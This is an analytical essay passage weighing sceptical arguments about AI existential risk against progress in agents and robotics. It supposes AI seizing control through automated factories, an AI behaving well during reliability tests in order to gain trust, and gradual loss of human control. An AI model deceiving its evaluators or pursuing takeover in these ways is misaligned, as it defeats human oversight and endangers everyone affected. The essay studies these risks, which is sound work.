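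Several counterarguments to AI existential risk concern what an AI would want. An AI could be very good at making Walmart profitable without trying to control everything that might affect the company's profits. If its goals were short-term, it would have little reason to plan a takeover. Its values might also be close enough to ours to be safe without matching them exactly, since people's values differ too. Grace points out that AI learned from examples to draw convincing human faces without leaving out the nose, so it might learn human values equally well.

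These arguments don't depend on the physical argument, because more robots wouldn't change an AI's goals. One of them is weaker now than when Grace made it. She imagined a safe future in which customers mostly wanted systems that transformed text or images without trying to achieve anything in the world, but companies now sell agents that do try to achieve things in the world.

Grace's arguments about power are more vulnerable. She observes that people owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation, since a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water. She argues that an AI slightly cleverer than any person would therefore be far weaker than society, particularly if people didn't let it own property or hold office. She adds that taking over the world would be an extremely inefficient way to achieve most goals. But automated factories would reduce the resources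 a takeover required, and an AI that controlled them would need less cooperation from people.

Grace compared AI to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from society's and are more capable than any individual, yet haven't destroyed the world. She noted that this may be because they consist of people, who can restrain them. That explanation applies less as machines replace the people. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", though she couldn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

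Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their argument more on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that people would give an AI great power before it had proved reliable in less important jobs.

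Most of this argument would hold even if robots became cheap, since a hospital or an army could still refuse to trust them. The argument is weakest for an industry that adopts AI much faster than others. If Ajeya Cotra is right that AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate themselves, caution in hospitals won't slow them down. Reliability tests would also miss an AI that behaved well in order to gain trust.

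Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends spending most time and money on harms more urgent than superintelligence. It accepts that building superintelligence before solving the problem of its goals would be extremely risky, but considers that prospect remote. It cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and claims that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research as well as an ordinary human technician.

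That claim looks out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Software work is a large part of AI research, though only part of research in general. Progress in software has already weakened the Brookings argument, though progress in robotics would do little to refute it. The experts' median date of 2050 still gives the argument some support. In any case, a view about priorities isn't an estimate of risk, because someone can think the danger is large and still have good reasons to work on another problem first.

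### The case for concern if the physical argument succeeds

If the sceptics are right about machines, and AI will depend on human workers for the rest of the century, anyone whose estimate of existential risk came mainly from the chance of sudden extinction by a rogue AI should lower it a great deal. RAND's conclusion that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible, also supports a lower estimate.

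Even if physical limits kept robots scarce, developers would still have to find out whether an AI system had the goals they intended. People could still hand over so many decisions to AI that they couldn't take them back. Those who fear a gradual loss of control would therefore have little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

People could also use AI to seize lasting power over other people. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such a government might fall later, so this is not an estimate of existential risk. But if AI helped such a government make its rule permanent, the loss could be existential in Bostrom's sense. The government would already have police and soldiers to do the physical work.

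Even a much lower estimate of the risk might not change what governments should do. One of the 2023 sceptics said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".
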